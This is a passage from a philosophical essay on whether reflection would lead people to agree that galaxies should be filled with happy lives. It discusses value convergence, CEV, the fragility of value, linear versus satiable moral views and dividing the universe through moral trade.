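The proponent argues from how we already treat moral opinions. When we change our minds after reflecting, we can often give reasons that would have persuaded our earlier selves. We give extra weight to the views of smart people who have thought about a question for longer than we have. And if we had to give someone control of the universe, we would care more about whether they would work hard to find out what was right than about what they currently believed. These habits would make little sense if reflection changed people's views at random. They are stronger in ethics than in aesthetics, though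 they seem less secure than in mathematics.

Critics replied that these habits show only that we share some assumptions and methods, and that conformity could explain much of the overlap. We may also choose whom to defer to partly by whether their conclusions seem sensible to us, so a total utilitarian and an anti-natalist would probably defer to different people.

The proponent divides the possibilities into three:

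- **40 per cent:** each person's idealised values would be significantly different, and the convergence we see today would disappear as reflection went further.
- **15 per cent:** many humans would converge, but because of quirks of human nature, so other kinds of mind wouldn't join them.
- **45 per cent:** human values would converge on something more universal, which some alien minds would share.

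The proponent thinks convergence among humans alone is the least likely possibility because it requires something special about human minds. Human minds would have to be similar enough to converge with one another, while other minds were too different to converge with them.

Whether aliens would agree doesn't matter for deciding what to do with the galaxies, so the relevant figure is the combined probability of the two kinds of convergence, which is 60 per cent. (The 75 per cent may be higher because minds could also come to share an aim by bargaining rather than by argument.) The probability that people would agree to fill space could be higher than 60 per cent, because people with very different values can agree on one verdict, as Ana and Ben did. It could also be lower, because people might converge on neutrality or on leaving the galaxies empty.

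People who debate convergence disagree about where to look for it. In one online exchange, a participant suggested that ethics might have an objective core in *axiology*, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes. Another replied that axiology was where they were most confident there would be no convergence. The choice about what to do with space involves population ethics, which belongs to axiology, so their disagreement applies directly to that choice.

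If reflection brings people closer together, the values they start with matter less than how well they reflect. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* therefore suggests that developers should give higher priority to AI that helps people become wiser, cooperate and reflect. Such AI would be useful even if reflection didn't bring people closer together, because they would at least find out how much they disagreed.

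### Starting together and drifting apart

Forethought is more pessimistic. It thinks much of today's agreement is weak evidence of where reflection would lead. Some of it comes from pressure to conform. For example, polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Because this change followed federal pressure, it is weak evidence about the merits of monogamy.

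People with different goals can also want the same means, as the missionary and the playboy did. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants can both spend their careers fighting disease. But once technology can redesign minds, they will want different lives. The first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss, and the second would object that a person in that state has hardly any desires to satisfy. They could both still think that either life was better than none, unless the second came to see the bliss as worthless.

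Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres will still be close, whichever directions they choose. If they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far. They could go much further by consulting AI advisers with different training and personalities, or by turning themselves into one of a million new kinds of mind.

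Whether this threatens agreement about the galaxies depends on the kind of walk. Suppose opinions lie along a line, where people to the right of zero prefer happy lives and people to the left prefer emptiness. Surveys suggest people mildly favour adding happy people, so let everyone start three steps to the right of zero. They then take many more steps, each to the left or right. The table shows roughly what share would end up preferring happy lives.

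| Steps taken | Left and right equally likely | 55% of steps to the right | 55% of steps to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 90% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 51% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

If each step is pure chance, reflection gradually destroys the agreement that people started with. But if good arguments push people even slightly to the right, nearly everyone ends up on that side, though they still spread out. After 10,000 steps, two people who began in the same place would be more than a hundred steps apart on average. People's values can therefore drift far apart while they come to agree on a verdict. A slight push to the left would instead lead nearly everyone to agree on emptiness.

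We know very little about which way reflection would move people. Broome's argument against neutrality should move some towards filling the galaxies, while learning more about extreme suffering might move others away from it. In Caviola and colleagues' experiment, thinking hard moved people only weakly towards adding lives.

Past moral change is a poor guide too. We judge it by modern values, so we should expect it to look like progress. Forethought notes that a total utilitarian could see the fall in family sizes as an enormous loss. If the American fertility rate had never dropped below four, the country would now have more than a billion people. The fall isn't direct evidence of what parents want done with the universe, but it should make us less confident that moral progress leads towards total utilitarianism.

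### With and without moral facts

Forethought's main argument against convergence covers two possibilities. One is *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, better reasoning should bring people's moral beliefs closer together, much as it does in mathematics. But Forethought thinks the truth would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien.

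If moral realism is true, people are more likely to agree about what to do with the galaxies, but we still don't know what they would agree on. Preventing suffering might take priority over everything else, and empty galaxies might be better than any realistic alternative. Or happy lives might have enormous value. Someone who finds the value of happy lives obvious should still take the other possibility seriously, because a truth that doesn't depend on our opinions may not match them.

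*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Forethought focuses on *subjectivism*, especially a form in which the better outcome, for each person, is the one an idealised version of that person would prefer. On this view there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions, because ethics has many "free parameters", or settings that facts and logic leave open. To want the same future, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of countless possible experiences is best. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

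Agreement is much easier if the only question is whether happy lives are better than nothing. Two utilitarians could argue for a million years about which kind of bliss was best, and each would still prefer the other's choice to an empty universe. Only a few of a person's views affect their answer, such as whether an extra happy life makes an outcome better, how much suffering counts against happiness, and whether anything has value apart from minds. But if even one of these views favours emptiness strongly enough, that person will prefer an empty universe.

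People can also differ in how they reflect, including how they resolve inconsistencies, how much they trust intuitions compared with simple theories, which arguments they find persuasive and how far they let themselves move from their original views. Suppose Maria believes that adding happy people is neutral, that "neutral" means "equally good", and that it is better to create very happy people than slightly happy ones. Broome showed that these beliefs conflict. If Maria likes simple theories, she may give up neutrality and decide to fill the galaxies. If she trusts her intuition about neutrality more, she may conclude that full and empty galaxies are incomparable. She could reach either conclusion without making an error of fact or logic.

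Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each representing millions of years of thought, from different starting points and by different methods. If 70 per cent of Maria's simulated selves favoured happy lives and 30 per cent didn't, it would be unclear what Maria would want "on reflection". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that different ways of idealising a person can give different results, and that if nothing else settles which result counts, the person has to make a choice and can't simply discover what they value.

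If everyone were exactly like Maria, no two people would differ, but an AI would still find no clear answer. If 99.9 per cent of everyone's simulated selves favoured happy lives, the choice of method would hardly matter. We don't know which case is closer to the truth.

### Whose minds, and who decides how to extrapolate them?

An AI's designers would also have to decide whose reflections it should consult. In *CEV*, a critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, Tomasik asks why the proposal should include only living humans, and not animals, dead humans, or humans who might have been born but weren't. He argues that wherever the designers draw the line, they have already put their own values into the process.

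The most important of these groups for deciding what happens to the galaxies is the people who might exist. By Bostrom's estimate, there could be 10⁵⁸ of them. If they all had a vote and wanted to live, they would outnumber the living by so much that the votes of people on Earth would not affect the result. If they had no vote, their happiness would count only as much as living people cared about it. The designer's choice of voters therefore largely determines the result.

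Tomasik also thinks there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate the same minds. He describes human values as a thousand random shards of intuition, left behind by evolution and upbringing. Even a slight change in which shards the process emphasised might produce a drastically different outcome. He gives abortion as an example of a conflict that reflection hasn't resolved. Non-religious people who have thought long and hard about whether it is wrong still disagree.

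Abortion is an imperfect comparison, because that dispute is largely about the rights of beings who already exist. But after long study, philosophers also still disagree about population ethics, where no such rights are at stake.

One reader replied that a process can leave some details open without being arbitrary, because any reasonable extrapolation of human wishes will rule out most possible goals, including filling the universe with paperclips. This is a good answer to the charge that CEV could produce anything, but different reasonable extrapolations might still lead to different uses of the galaxies. The same reader warned that if designers could leave out values they found abhorrent, every group would have a reason to race to build its AI first.

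Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between people with different values, but he remained apprehensive about CEV's possible conclusions.

### What would strangers expect each other to say?

A 2026 proposal describes how beings might reach moral agreement even if all they have in common is belonging to successful civilisations. It uses the idea of a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two friends who have agreed to meet in Paris but can't contact each other to choose a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

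Suppose beings from every plausible kind of civilisation have to say whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. They can all see that a civilisation has trouble planning anything if its members keep taking one another's resources, and that it is much harder to make a case for stealing. So they expect one another to say "bad". In the proposal's terms, this makes stealing *Schelling-bad*. It doesn't mean that stealing is never justified or that every civilisation avoids it, and a civilisation could recognise the norm without endorsing it.

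One critic doubted that even this example works. In an AI civilisation, countless agents might serve one central intelligence, shutting one another down and taking one another's resources whenever this was efficient. Stealing might never come up there as a moral issue. The reply was that if they took one another's resources so often, it would be strange to regard them as separate agents.

Another critic questioned how to choose the imaginary population. The proposal suggests asking each being which population it would imagine, averaging the answers and repeating the exercise. The critic worried that this could end with a population dominated by beings who imagine only themselves. The reply was that civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and are useful.

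The proposal doesn't discuss whether to fill empty galaxies with happy lives, but it would probably favour doing so. It gives an advantage to norms that help civilisations survive and grow, and a civilisation that approves of settling empty space will tend to become larger than one that doesn't. This advantage has little to do with happiness, since a civilisation of miserable or unconscious workers might spread just as far. Those who prefer to leave the galaxies alone would be outnumbered because they had stayed at home, not because their arguments were worse. An anti-natalist could correctly predict that most civilisations would favour filling the galaxies and still think they were wrong.

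### Would the dissenters have to be mistaken?

Everyone would come to agree that happy lives are better than emptiness only if each person who now disagrees has a false belief, holds inconsistent views, or cares about something they would stop caring about on reflection. This is more plausible for some dissenters than for others.

Some anti-natalists think that nearly all lives contain more bad than good. They might change their minds about filling the galaxies if they learned that an AI could reliably create much better lives. But Benatar's argument doesn't depend on how good the lives are, as long as they contain something bad. Critics have found a contradiction in what he says about lives that contain nothing bad, but he could resolve it in more than one way. He could admit that such lives are better than non-existence and welcome galaxies full of them. Or he could say that they can't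 be compared with non-existence, which would leave him with no preference for filling the galaxies.

People with suffering-focused views may be consistent. Tomasik, replying to a comment on his critique, said that he cared a lot about suffering, a little about happiness and not at all about anything else. No fact or rule of logic seems to require him to care more about happiness. But even his small concern for happiness would give him a reason to create new people if an AI could guarantee that they would never suffer. Someone who saw no value in happiness would be indifferent to creating them. Most of the disagreement here is about how much suffering the galaxies would contain, and how much risk of it is acceptable.

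Preservationists may be the hardest to persuade. Someone who values untouched rock and gas already knows that it is lifeless, and the prospect of better lives wouldn't answer her objection to using it. She might lose this attachment after thinking about the 10⁵⁸ happy lives that preservation would prevent, or she might find that it is one of the few values she never doubted.

If moral realism is true, any of these people could be mistaken even if they had no inconsistencies and no false beliefs about other matters, and so could those who favour happy lives. If realism is false, a dissenter whose values survived her own reflection wouldn't be making any mistake, and anyone who disagreed could claim at most that few people would be like her. In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, about 7 per cent of Americans said human extinction would be good. We don't know how many of them would say the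 same after reflecting, or how many would also want the galaxies empty.

People who think neither option is better may be a larger group, and they needn't be mistaken either if Rabinowicz's defence of neutrality succeeds.

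## Does agreeing that happy lives beat emptiness settle which lives to create?

Even if reflection led nearly everyone to prefer galaxies full of happy lives to empty ones, an AI would still have to decide which happy lives to create. It could choose among far more kinds of life than have ever existed on Earth. If people valued all these kinds about equally, the choice wouldn't matter much. But people who agree about ordinary lives may disagree sharply about the extreme ones an AI could create. In that case, most of what they care about would depend on a choice their agreement doesn't settle.

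### Two people who both reject emptiness

Farah thinks only pleasure makes a life good. Gus thinks good lives contain friendship, discovery and achievement, and that lives should differ from one another. The table shows how much value each sees in three uses of a single star's matter and energy. As with Ana and Ben, each column has its own scale.

| Use of the star | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 0 | 0 |
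| Uniform bliss | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rich, varied lives | 2 | 1,000 |

Neither Farah nor Gus ranks emptiness above any other option. Yet if the AI creates rich lives everywhere, Farah gets 2 per star when she could have had 1,000, so she loses 99.8 per cent of the possible value. If it creates uniform bliss everywhere, Gus loses all of it. More stars wouldn't change these percentages, because they would multiply what each person gets and what each could have had by the same number.

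Gus doesn't quite accept that happy lives beat emptiness, since he scores uniform bliss the same as nothing. If he scored it 1 instead of 0, he would fully accept that they do and still lose 99.9 per cent.

Farah thinks rich lives, Gus's favourite outcome, are only slightly better than emptiness, which they both rank last. She would rather take a 1 in 400 chance of uniform bliss, with a 99.75 per cent risk of empty galaxies, than be certain of rich lives, because she values that gamble at 2.5 per star, more than she values rich lives.

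These scores are invented, and real people might be much closer together. Whether they are depends partly on what happens to moral views in extreme cases.

### Where moral views part

The person with the most of one quality rarely has the most of a related one. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains this with a model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated to each other. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation measures how spread out a group is). About 500 people will then be three standard deviations above average. None of the ten is likely to be unusually conscientious, but a few of the 500 probably are, and they will be richer than the ten.

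Blogger Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) argues that the same thing happens with happiness and morality. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries rank highest. Latin American countries rank highest for positive emotion, and African countries for how meaningful people find their lives. But everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. We learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, which fit several definitions. Two people can therefore agree on almost every ordinary question about happiness without noticing that they mean different things by it.

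Alexander thinks we learn morality in a similar way. Under nearly every moral theory, stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But if we follow the theories far enough, a utilitarian should tile the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer should spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. He compares this to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a track as far as West Oakland before heading for opposite ends of the bay. Decisions about how to use whole galaxies are far beyond the point where the theories start to disagree.

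Alexander noticed that his two comparisons don't match. The person with the strongest arm still has a very good grip, but a religious believer would find a universe of drugged bliss abominable rather than second best.

A calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an AI picks one person's favourite from a million possible uses of space. The table shows roughly how much a second person gets, as a share of what their own favourite would have given them. A correlation of 1 means the two people's scores always rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the middle column, value follows a bell curve, and the share is measured from the average option. In the last column, value rises tenfold with each standard deviation, so a few options are vastly better than the rest.

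| Correlation | Bell curve | Tenfold per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.001% |

Two people lose little by disagreeing about which option is best if their views are closely related and no option is vastly better than the others. But one person's favourite can be nearly worthless to the other if their views are only loosely related and a few options are far better than the rest, as is the case for Farah and Gus.

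Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, argues that a few uses of resources are probably far better than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern, and the value of experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him, though Forethought doubts he would have done it. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, since people may misremember intensity, and an intense experience isn't necessarily valuable. But human brains are very similar, and an AI could build minds that differed far more.

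This matters even if we aren't confident about it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the best use of a star is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary happy use, and a 90 per cent chance that it is only twice as good. On average, the best use is then about 100 times as good.

One of Alexander's readers suggested a cautious rule for choosing between moral views. The rule scales the views so that they roughly agree about ordinary cases, then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. For Farah and Gus, the lowest score is 0 for emptiness, 0 for uniform bliss and 2 for rich lives. The rule therefore picks rich lives, which gives Gus everything and Farah almost nothing. It protects people from disaster but doesn't ensure that each of them gets much of what they want.

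An AI might find a life that suited them both. If a rich life full of intense pleasure scored 400 with Farah and 600 with Gus, an AI following the cautious rule would create that life. Whether such a life is possible depends on how much the two goals compete for resources. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be a brief, simple experience running on a computer the size of a sugar cube, with no room for friends or discoveries. Adding friendships would then use up matter that Farah wanted for pleasure.

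Another reader thought we should avoid situations that our moral ideas can't handle. In space, this might mean creating only lives much like good human lives today. But Farah would still lose nearly everything, as would anyone who thought much better kinds of life were possible.

### One missing ingredient

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile as well as complicated, meaning that it has several crucial parts and a future missing just one of them could be worth almost nothing. Suppose an AI learns everything people value except their dislike of repetition. It might find the best experience a mind could have and replay it across the galaxies for as long as the stars lasted, with each moment looking wonderful by itself.

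Yudkowsky gave two other examples. An AI that cared how lives felt, but not whether the feelings matched reality, could create minds that felt they had made great discoveries or helped their friends, though neither the discoveries nor the friends were real. An AI that cared about everything except experience could fill space with real discoveries that nobody was conscious to enjoy, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

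He was mainly warning about AIs that don't share human values, but his first example also involves tiling the universe with happy lives. Someone could think these galaxies were slightly better than empty ones and still agree with him that they lacked almost everything worthwhile.

One reader didn't share Yudkowsky's intuition that endlessly repeating a superb experience would make the future worthless. This disagreement weakens Yudkowsky's claim about what humans value. But it strengthens the objection to relying on the agreement that happy lives beat emptiness, because it shows that people can disagree about almost the whole value of a happy universe. Another reader pointed out that an AI could preserve human values in general and still create a future he found horrifying, though better than a galaxy of paperclips. The reply was that his horror might not last long, and that no human brain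 is competent to judge the entire future.

A third reader argued that a process is less fragile if people can correct it along the way. You are more likely to get a 12-digit phone number right if you write down each digit as you hear it than if you memorise the whole number first. An AI could likewise settle one galaxy, ask people what was missing and do better with the next. This would help as long as the people it asked could recognise the problem, but the inhabitants might be poor judges because they could be designed to be content with a mediocre life.

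In Forethought's simple model of fragility, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If there are five factors and each scores 0.5, the future achieves 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of the possible value. A high average doesn't guarantee a good result either. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

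In this model, a future is better than emptiness as long as no factor is zero. For a future to have half of the possible value, five equal factors would each have to reach 0.87, and for 90 per cent, 0.98. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives still has only 3.4 per cent of the possible value, and only about one future in 1,300 has more than half.

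These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that we should multiply the factors rather than average them. Five factors at half their best would average 50 per cent. To support multiplying, Forethought describes people who have almost everything they need but suffer from severe depression or chronic pain, and suggests their well-being may be much closer to an average person's than to that of the best lives. That seems right, but an average life is still worth a good deal, so strict multiplication probably exaggerates the damage from one flaw.

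The other assumption is that the factors are independent. A wise and careful society would probably do well on several at once. In the extreme case where all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would get more than half of the possible value, which is still a minority but far more than if the factors were independent.

### What an AI would have to decide

Even a fairly detailed instruction to create happy lives would leave the AI with hard questions about what to build. The first is what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. If the answer is pleasure, the AI could create what Forethought calls "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but never grow or make their own choices. If the answer is getting what you want, the AI could satisfy desires with very few resources by creating beings who wanted only to count to ten.

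If several goods matter, the AI also has to know how to weigh them against each other. Gus wants friendship, achievement and variety, but he might not know how much achievement would make up for a lonely life. A small difference in the weights could change which life was best, and the AI would then copy that life across billions of galaxies.

The AI also needs to know which physical systems are conscious. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, warns against judging this by behaviour. He imagines that people silently say "I sneezed" to themselves whenever they sneeze, and that this inner remark is what matters morally. Seeing a dog sneeze wouldn't tell us whether it had made the remark too, because a sneeze doesn't require one. Similarly, a computer that talked and acted like a happy person might not feel any happiness.

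More knowledge might settle which systems are conscious, but not how much consciousness matters. Soares thinks it plausible that humanity, on reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of unconscious alien civilisations to an empty one, whereas Farah would consider neither better.

People could also disagree about *whether identical copies count separately*. If they do, the AI should find the best possible life and run it as many times as it can. If they don't, 10⁵⁸ copies of one life are worth no more than a single copy, and filling the universe with them would waste nearly all of it. This second view needs a rule for how different two lives must be before both count, since a change as small as the colour of one person's front door hardly seems enough to double the value of the universe.

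Variety could also matter to Gus even if he thinks every copy counts, because he might believe a civilisation is better if its members have different characters and projects. He would then accept some repetition, whereas someone who gave copies no weight would try to avoid it entirely.

The AI would also have to choose how long lives should last. Suppose the same computer could run either one life of a hundred years, with a total welfare of 50, or 36,500 lives of one day, with a welfare of 0.01 each. On the total view, the short lives are better because their welfare adds up to 365. A view with a critical level of 1 subtracts 1 from the welfare of each life, so the long life scores 49 and the short lives score −36,135 in total. Both views rank the long life above emptiness, but the critical-level view ranks emptiness above the short lives, even though every one of them is happy.

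Finally, people could object to how the new beings live together, even if they are all happy. It might be wrong for humans to own them as property, even if they enjoyed their work. If they had full rights and soon outnumbered human voters, they would control society, and someone who believed that specifically human values mattered might think almost everything of value had been lost. Forethought concludes that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views.

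Reflection might answer some of these questions, but people who resolve conflicts between their intuitions differently could still reach different answers.

### How good is a universe of fairly happy people?

Soares has sorted possible futures into seven grades, which help to show how little the agreed verdict rules out.

| Grade | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
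| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with typical, fairly happy people of 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | It is worse than that but no worse than emptiness, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
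| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than emptiness |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible |

An AI that filled the universe with fairly happy people would only just reach Pretty Good. A Weak Utopia would be better, and its people could still be human, with better protection from pointless misfortune and more chance to become who they want to be. Soares expects the best futures, though, to look unrecognisably alien to us, partly because they would contain very different kinds of mind.

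He also gave probabilities for these grades in several scenarios. He puts the chance of Strong Dystopia below 0.5 per cent in all of them, including one in which humans have the help of superintelligent AI and have solved every problem of aiming it at what they would ideally want. He thinks that giving up superintelligence would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well. Without it, he guesses that humans would have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of the reachable universe, because aliens or their AIs would probably take over eventually. He calls all his numbers rough and unstable.

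One reader complained, fairly, that asking about the first scenario was like asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Soares's optimism about superintelligence assumes people have already found a way to aim it at what they would ideally want, including the details Farah and Gus disagree about. It doesn't follow that an AI would do nearly as well if it knew only that happy lives were better than emptiness.

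A defender of coherent extrapolated volition predicts that Farah and Gus would agree on the details too. He expects that an AI that worked out the idealised values of his brain alone would reach the same final answers as one that consulted everyone. He says that his selfish desires would need very few resources and that he would want the AI to take everybody else's values into account. This is a good reason to expect people to be generous to each other, but not to expect them to agree. Farah might want Gus to get some of what he wants because she cares about him, and still think that the galaxies used his way were almost a complete waste.

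### How much is good enough?

Soares's scale ranks the futures but doesn't show how much they differ in value. If Pretty Good were worth 90 per cent of the best we could hope for, few people would mind an AI that aimed no higher.

Forethought measures these distances with gambles. It assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where the best feasible future is one better than about 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Forethought calls a future "mostly-great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and "near-best" if it is worth more than 0.9.

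Its example of a future that seems good enough is *common-sense utopia*. At any time, a hundred billion very happy people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science continues, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most of us would surely prefer this to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an even better future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. If we judged value the same way, common-sense utopia would be worth at least 0.6 times as much as that better future, and the target would be much wider than the product model suggests.

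Forethought accepts that this is intuitive but argues that most plausible moral views are more demanding. On a *linear view*, twice the resources, well used, produce twice the value. Forethought estimates that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, several times Yudkowsky and Soares's figure, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even if an AI used every galaxy, it would have to use most of the resources in very nearly the best way to produce a near-best future. On a linear view, then, only a narrow range of possible futures would be near-best.

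But on linear views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia within our solar system, and many people will find that absurd.

People can avoid this consequence if they hold a *satiable view*, which a small share of the available resources would almost fully satisfy. On such a view, once a few galaxies were flourishing, more would add very little. Forethought considers several views that cap value and argues that most are still hard to satisfy.

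The limit might apply to the universe as a whole, which is probably much larger than the part we can reach and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Anything humans did would then change the total only slightly. A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so for human purposes this view would be roughly linear.

If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, we also need to know how bad things count. Suppose we score the good and the bad separately, with limits of 1 for the good and −1 for the bad. If a common-sense utopia around one star scores at least 0.5, then an equally large amount of misery scores −0.5 or lower. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars, with misery around just one of them, would score almost 1 for the good but lose at least 0.5 for the bad, so its future would no longer be mostly-great. To achieve a mostly-great future, an AI would therefore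 have to eliminate practically everything bad.

Many kinds of future count as mostly-great only if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit on value. A vast amount of happiness can then make up for some misery. But if a future had a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them, adding a single star with a common-sense utopia would take it from being worth no more than extinction to being mostly-great. Forethought finds it very strange that such a small change could matter so much.

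This is a good reason to doubt the view, but people might still hold it on reflection. Someone might find the sudden jump less absurd than gambling away a wonderful future for a 0.001 per cent chance of a better one. Forethought also suspects that futures like common-sense utopia seem near-best partly because we would quickly get used to them and start noticing what was missing. That might mean that we expect too little now, or equally that people who have everything tend to be ungrateful.

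A person could also be unsure which view is right. Suppose she gives equal weight to a linear view and two views with an upper limit, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so she should consider it mostly-great. However, this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Forethought points out that, on this assumption, learning that the universe was a billion times larger would greatly reduce the linear view's influence on her decisions, even though on that view a larger universe gives us more to gain. On the methods Forethought finds more plausible, the linear view has more influence and common-sense utopia looks worse.

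Satiable views make the choice of lives less urgent, but they don't make every happy universe good enough. If Gus had a satiable view, a single galaxy of rich and varied lives might give him nearly all he wanted, and Farah would give up almost nothing. But he wouldn't get that galaxy in a universe filled entirely with uniform bliss.

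## Could people who still disagree divide the universe between them?

Farah and Gus might reflect for a million years and still want different things built around every star. An AI that had to serve them both could limit itself to acting on the values they share, or give each of them part of the universe to use as they liked.

### Acting only on shared values

CEV takes the first approach, and its original rules made it easier to block an action than to approve one. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

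A determined minority might therefore be able to stop an AI from filling the galaxies. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but suppose the AI multiplies the number of people on each side by how strongly they feel. Suppose also that 7 per cent of people prefer emptiness, the same share as the Americans who told Coleman and colleagues that human extinction would be good, and that the other 93 per cent prefer happy lives. The two sides then balance when each opponent feels about 13 times (93 ÷ 7) as strongly as each supporter. If half of humanity thought neither option better and 7 per cent still preferred emptiness, only 43 per cent would support filling the galaxies, and opponents would need to feel about six times as strongly.

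A lifelong anti-natalist could easily care that much more than someone who mildly likes the idea of happy strangers in another galaxy. Under this rule, a proposal to fill space might fail even if more than nine in ten people supported it.

It would probably pass under other versions of CEV. Yudkowsky demoted his rules partly because they might require an unrealistic degree of unanimity, which would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. In Arbital's later wording, the AI acts to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would want the same things, and 93 per cent meets that condition. The result may therefore depend on a threshold that the designers choose before they extrapolate anyone's values.

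If dissent does block the choice, the galaxies stay empty, which is what the dissenters wanted. This needn't be final. CEV would keep options open where people hadn't made up their minds, and an AI can fill an empty galaxy later but can't easily empty a full one without killing its inhabitants. However, the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so a long enough delay would leave them empty permanently.

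Some critics think people's idealised values would have almost nothing in common. One of them argued in an online discussion that any threshold for agreement could go wrong. If the AI needs near-unanimity to act, a few people who think death is good for us could stop it from curing ageing. If the threshold is much lower, 99 per cent of people might agree to kill the other 1 per cent. A team that expected little overlap would also be tempted to extrapolate only its own members' values. Another participant hoped that nearly everyone would at least agree not to interfere with one another. The critic replied that many people today want to convert others by force or subjugate them, and that we can't assume they would change their minds on reflection.

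Even a clear overlap between people's views may give the AI too little guidance, since Farah and Gus could both rank an empty universe last and still disagree about what to build.

### Trading between moral views

If Farah and Gus divide the universe, they don't need to agree on what to build, and they may even benefit from disagreeing. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch, so both are better off if they swap. People with different moral views can similarly exchange commitments so that each thinks the result is morally better. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, notes that moral trade depends on the divisive beliefs that people usually see as a barrier to dealing with one another. Pelc thinks that even supporters and opponents of abortion could find such bargains if they structured them correctly.

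Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

In its much larger example, about dividing space, most people think a common-sense utopia would achieve most of the possible value, while a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could use every other galaxy they could reach. Each group would get a future very close to the best it could imagine.

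The utilitarians might manage this even if they were a tiny minority. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. A few people who care about distant galaxies might likewise get most of them from people who care mainly about what happens nearby.

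Groups that want resources at different times could also gain by trading. One might want them soon, to help people who are already alive, while another is happy to wait. They could trade risk too. If nobody could tell whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, a group that minded uncertainty less could accept a claim to it in return for a larger share elsewhere. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to enforce such contracts reliably and to find bargains that people would never have noticed.

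But the timing of the bargain also matters. Someone today might give up a claim to a million galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once people are very rich, they already have the things they can get enough of, and what they still want may grow in proportion to their resources. They would then be much harder to satisfy.

### What each side would get

Suppose Gus has a satiable view and would be content with one galaxy in a million. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, he needs 20,000. Farah, who has a linear view, would get the other 99.9999 per cent and nearly everything she wants. A thousand groups like Gus, each with a different ideal, would together take only 0.1 per cent.

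Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a similar bargain between humans and digital minds that can get far more well-being than humans can from the same resources. If humans kept 0.01 per cent of all resources, a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might be more than 90 per cent as good for ordinary humans as having everything, because even that share would make them astronomically rich.

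Dividing the universe helps much less when both views are linear. Farah scores a star of uniform bliss at 1,000 and a star of rich lives at 2, while Gus scores them at 0 and 1,000. The table shows what each gets as a share of the most they could have had.

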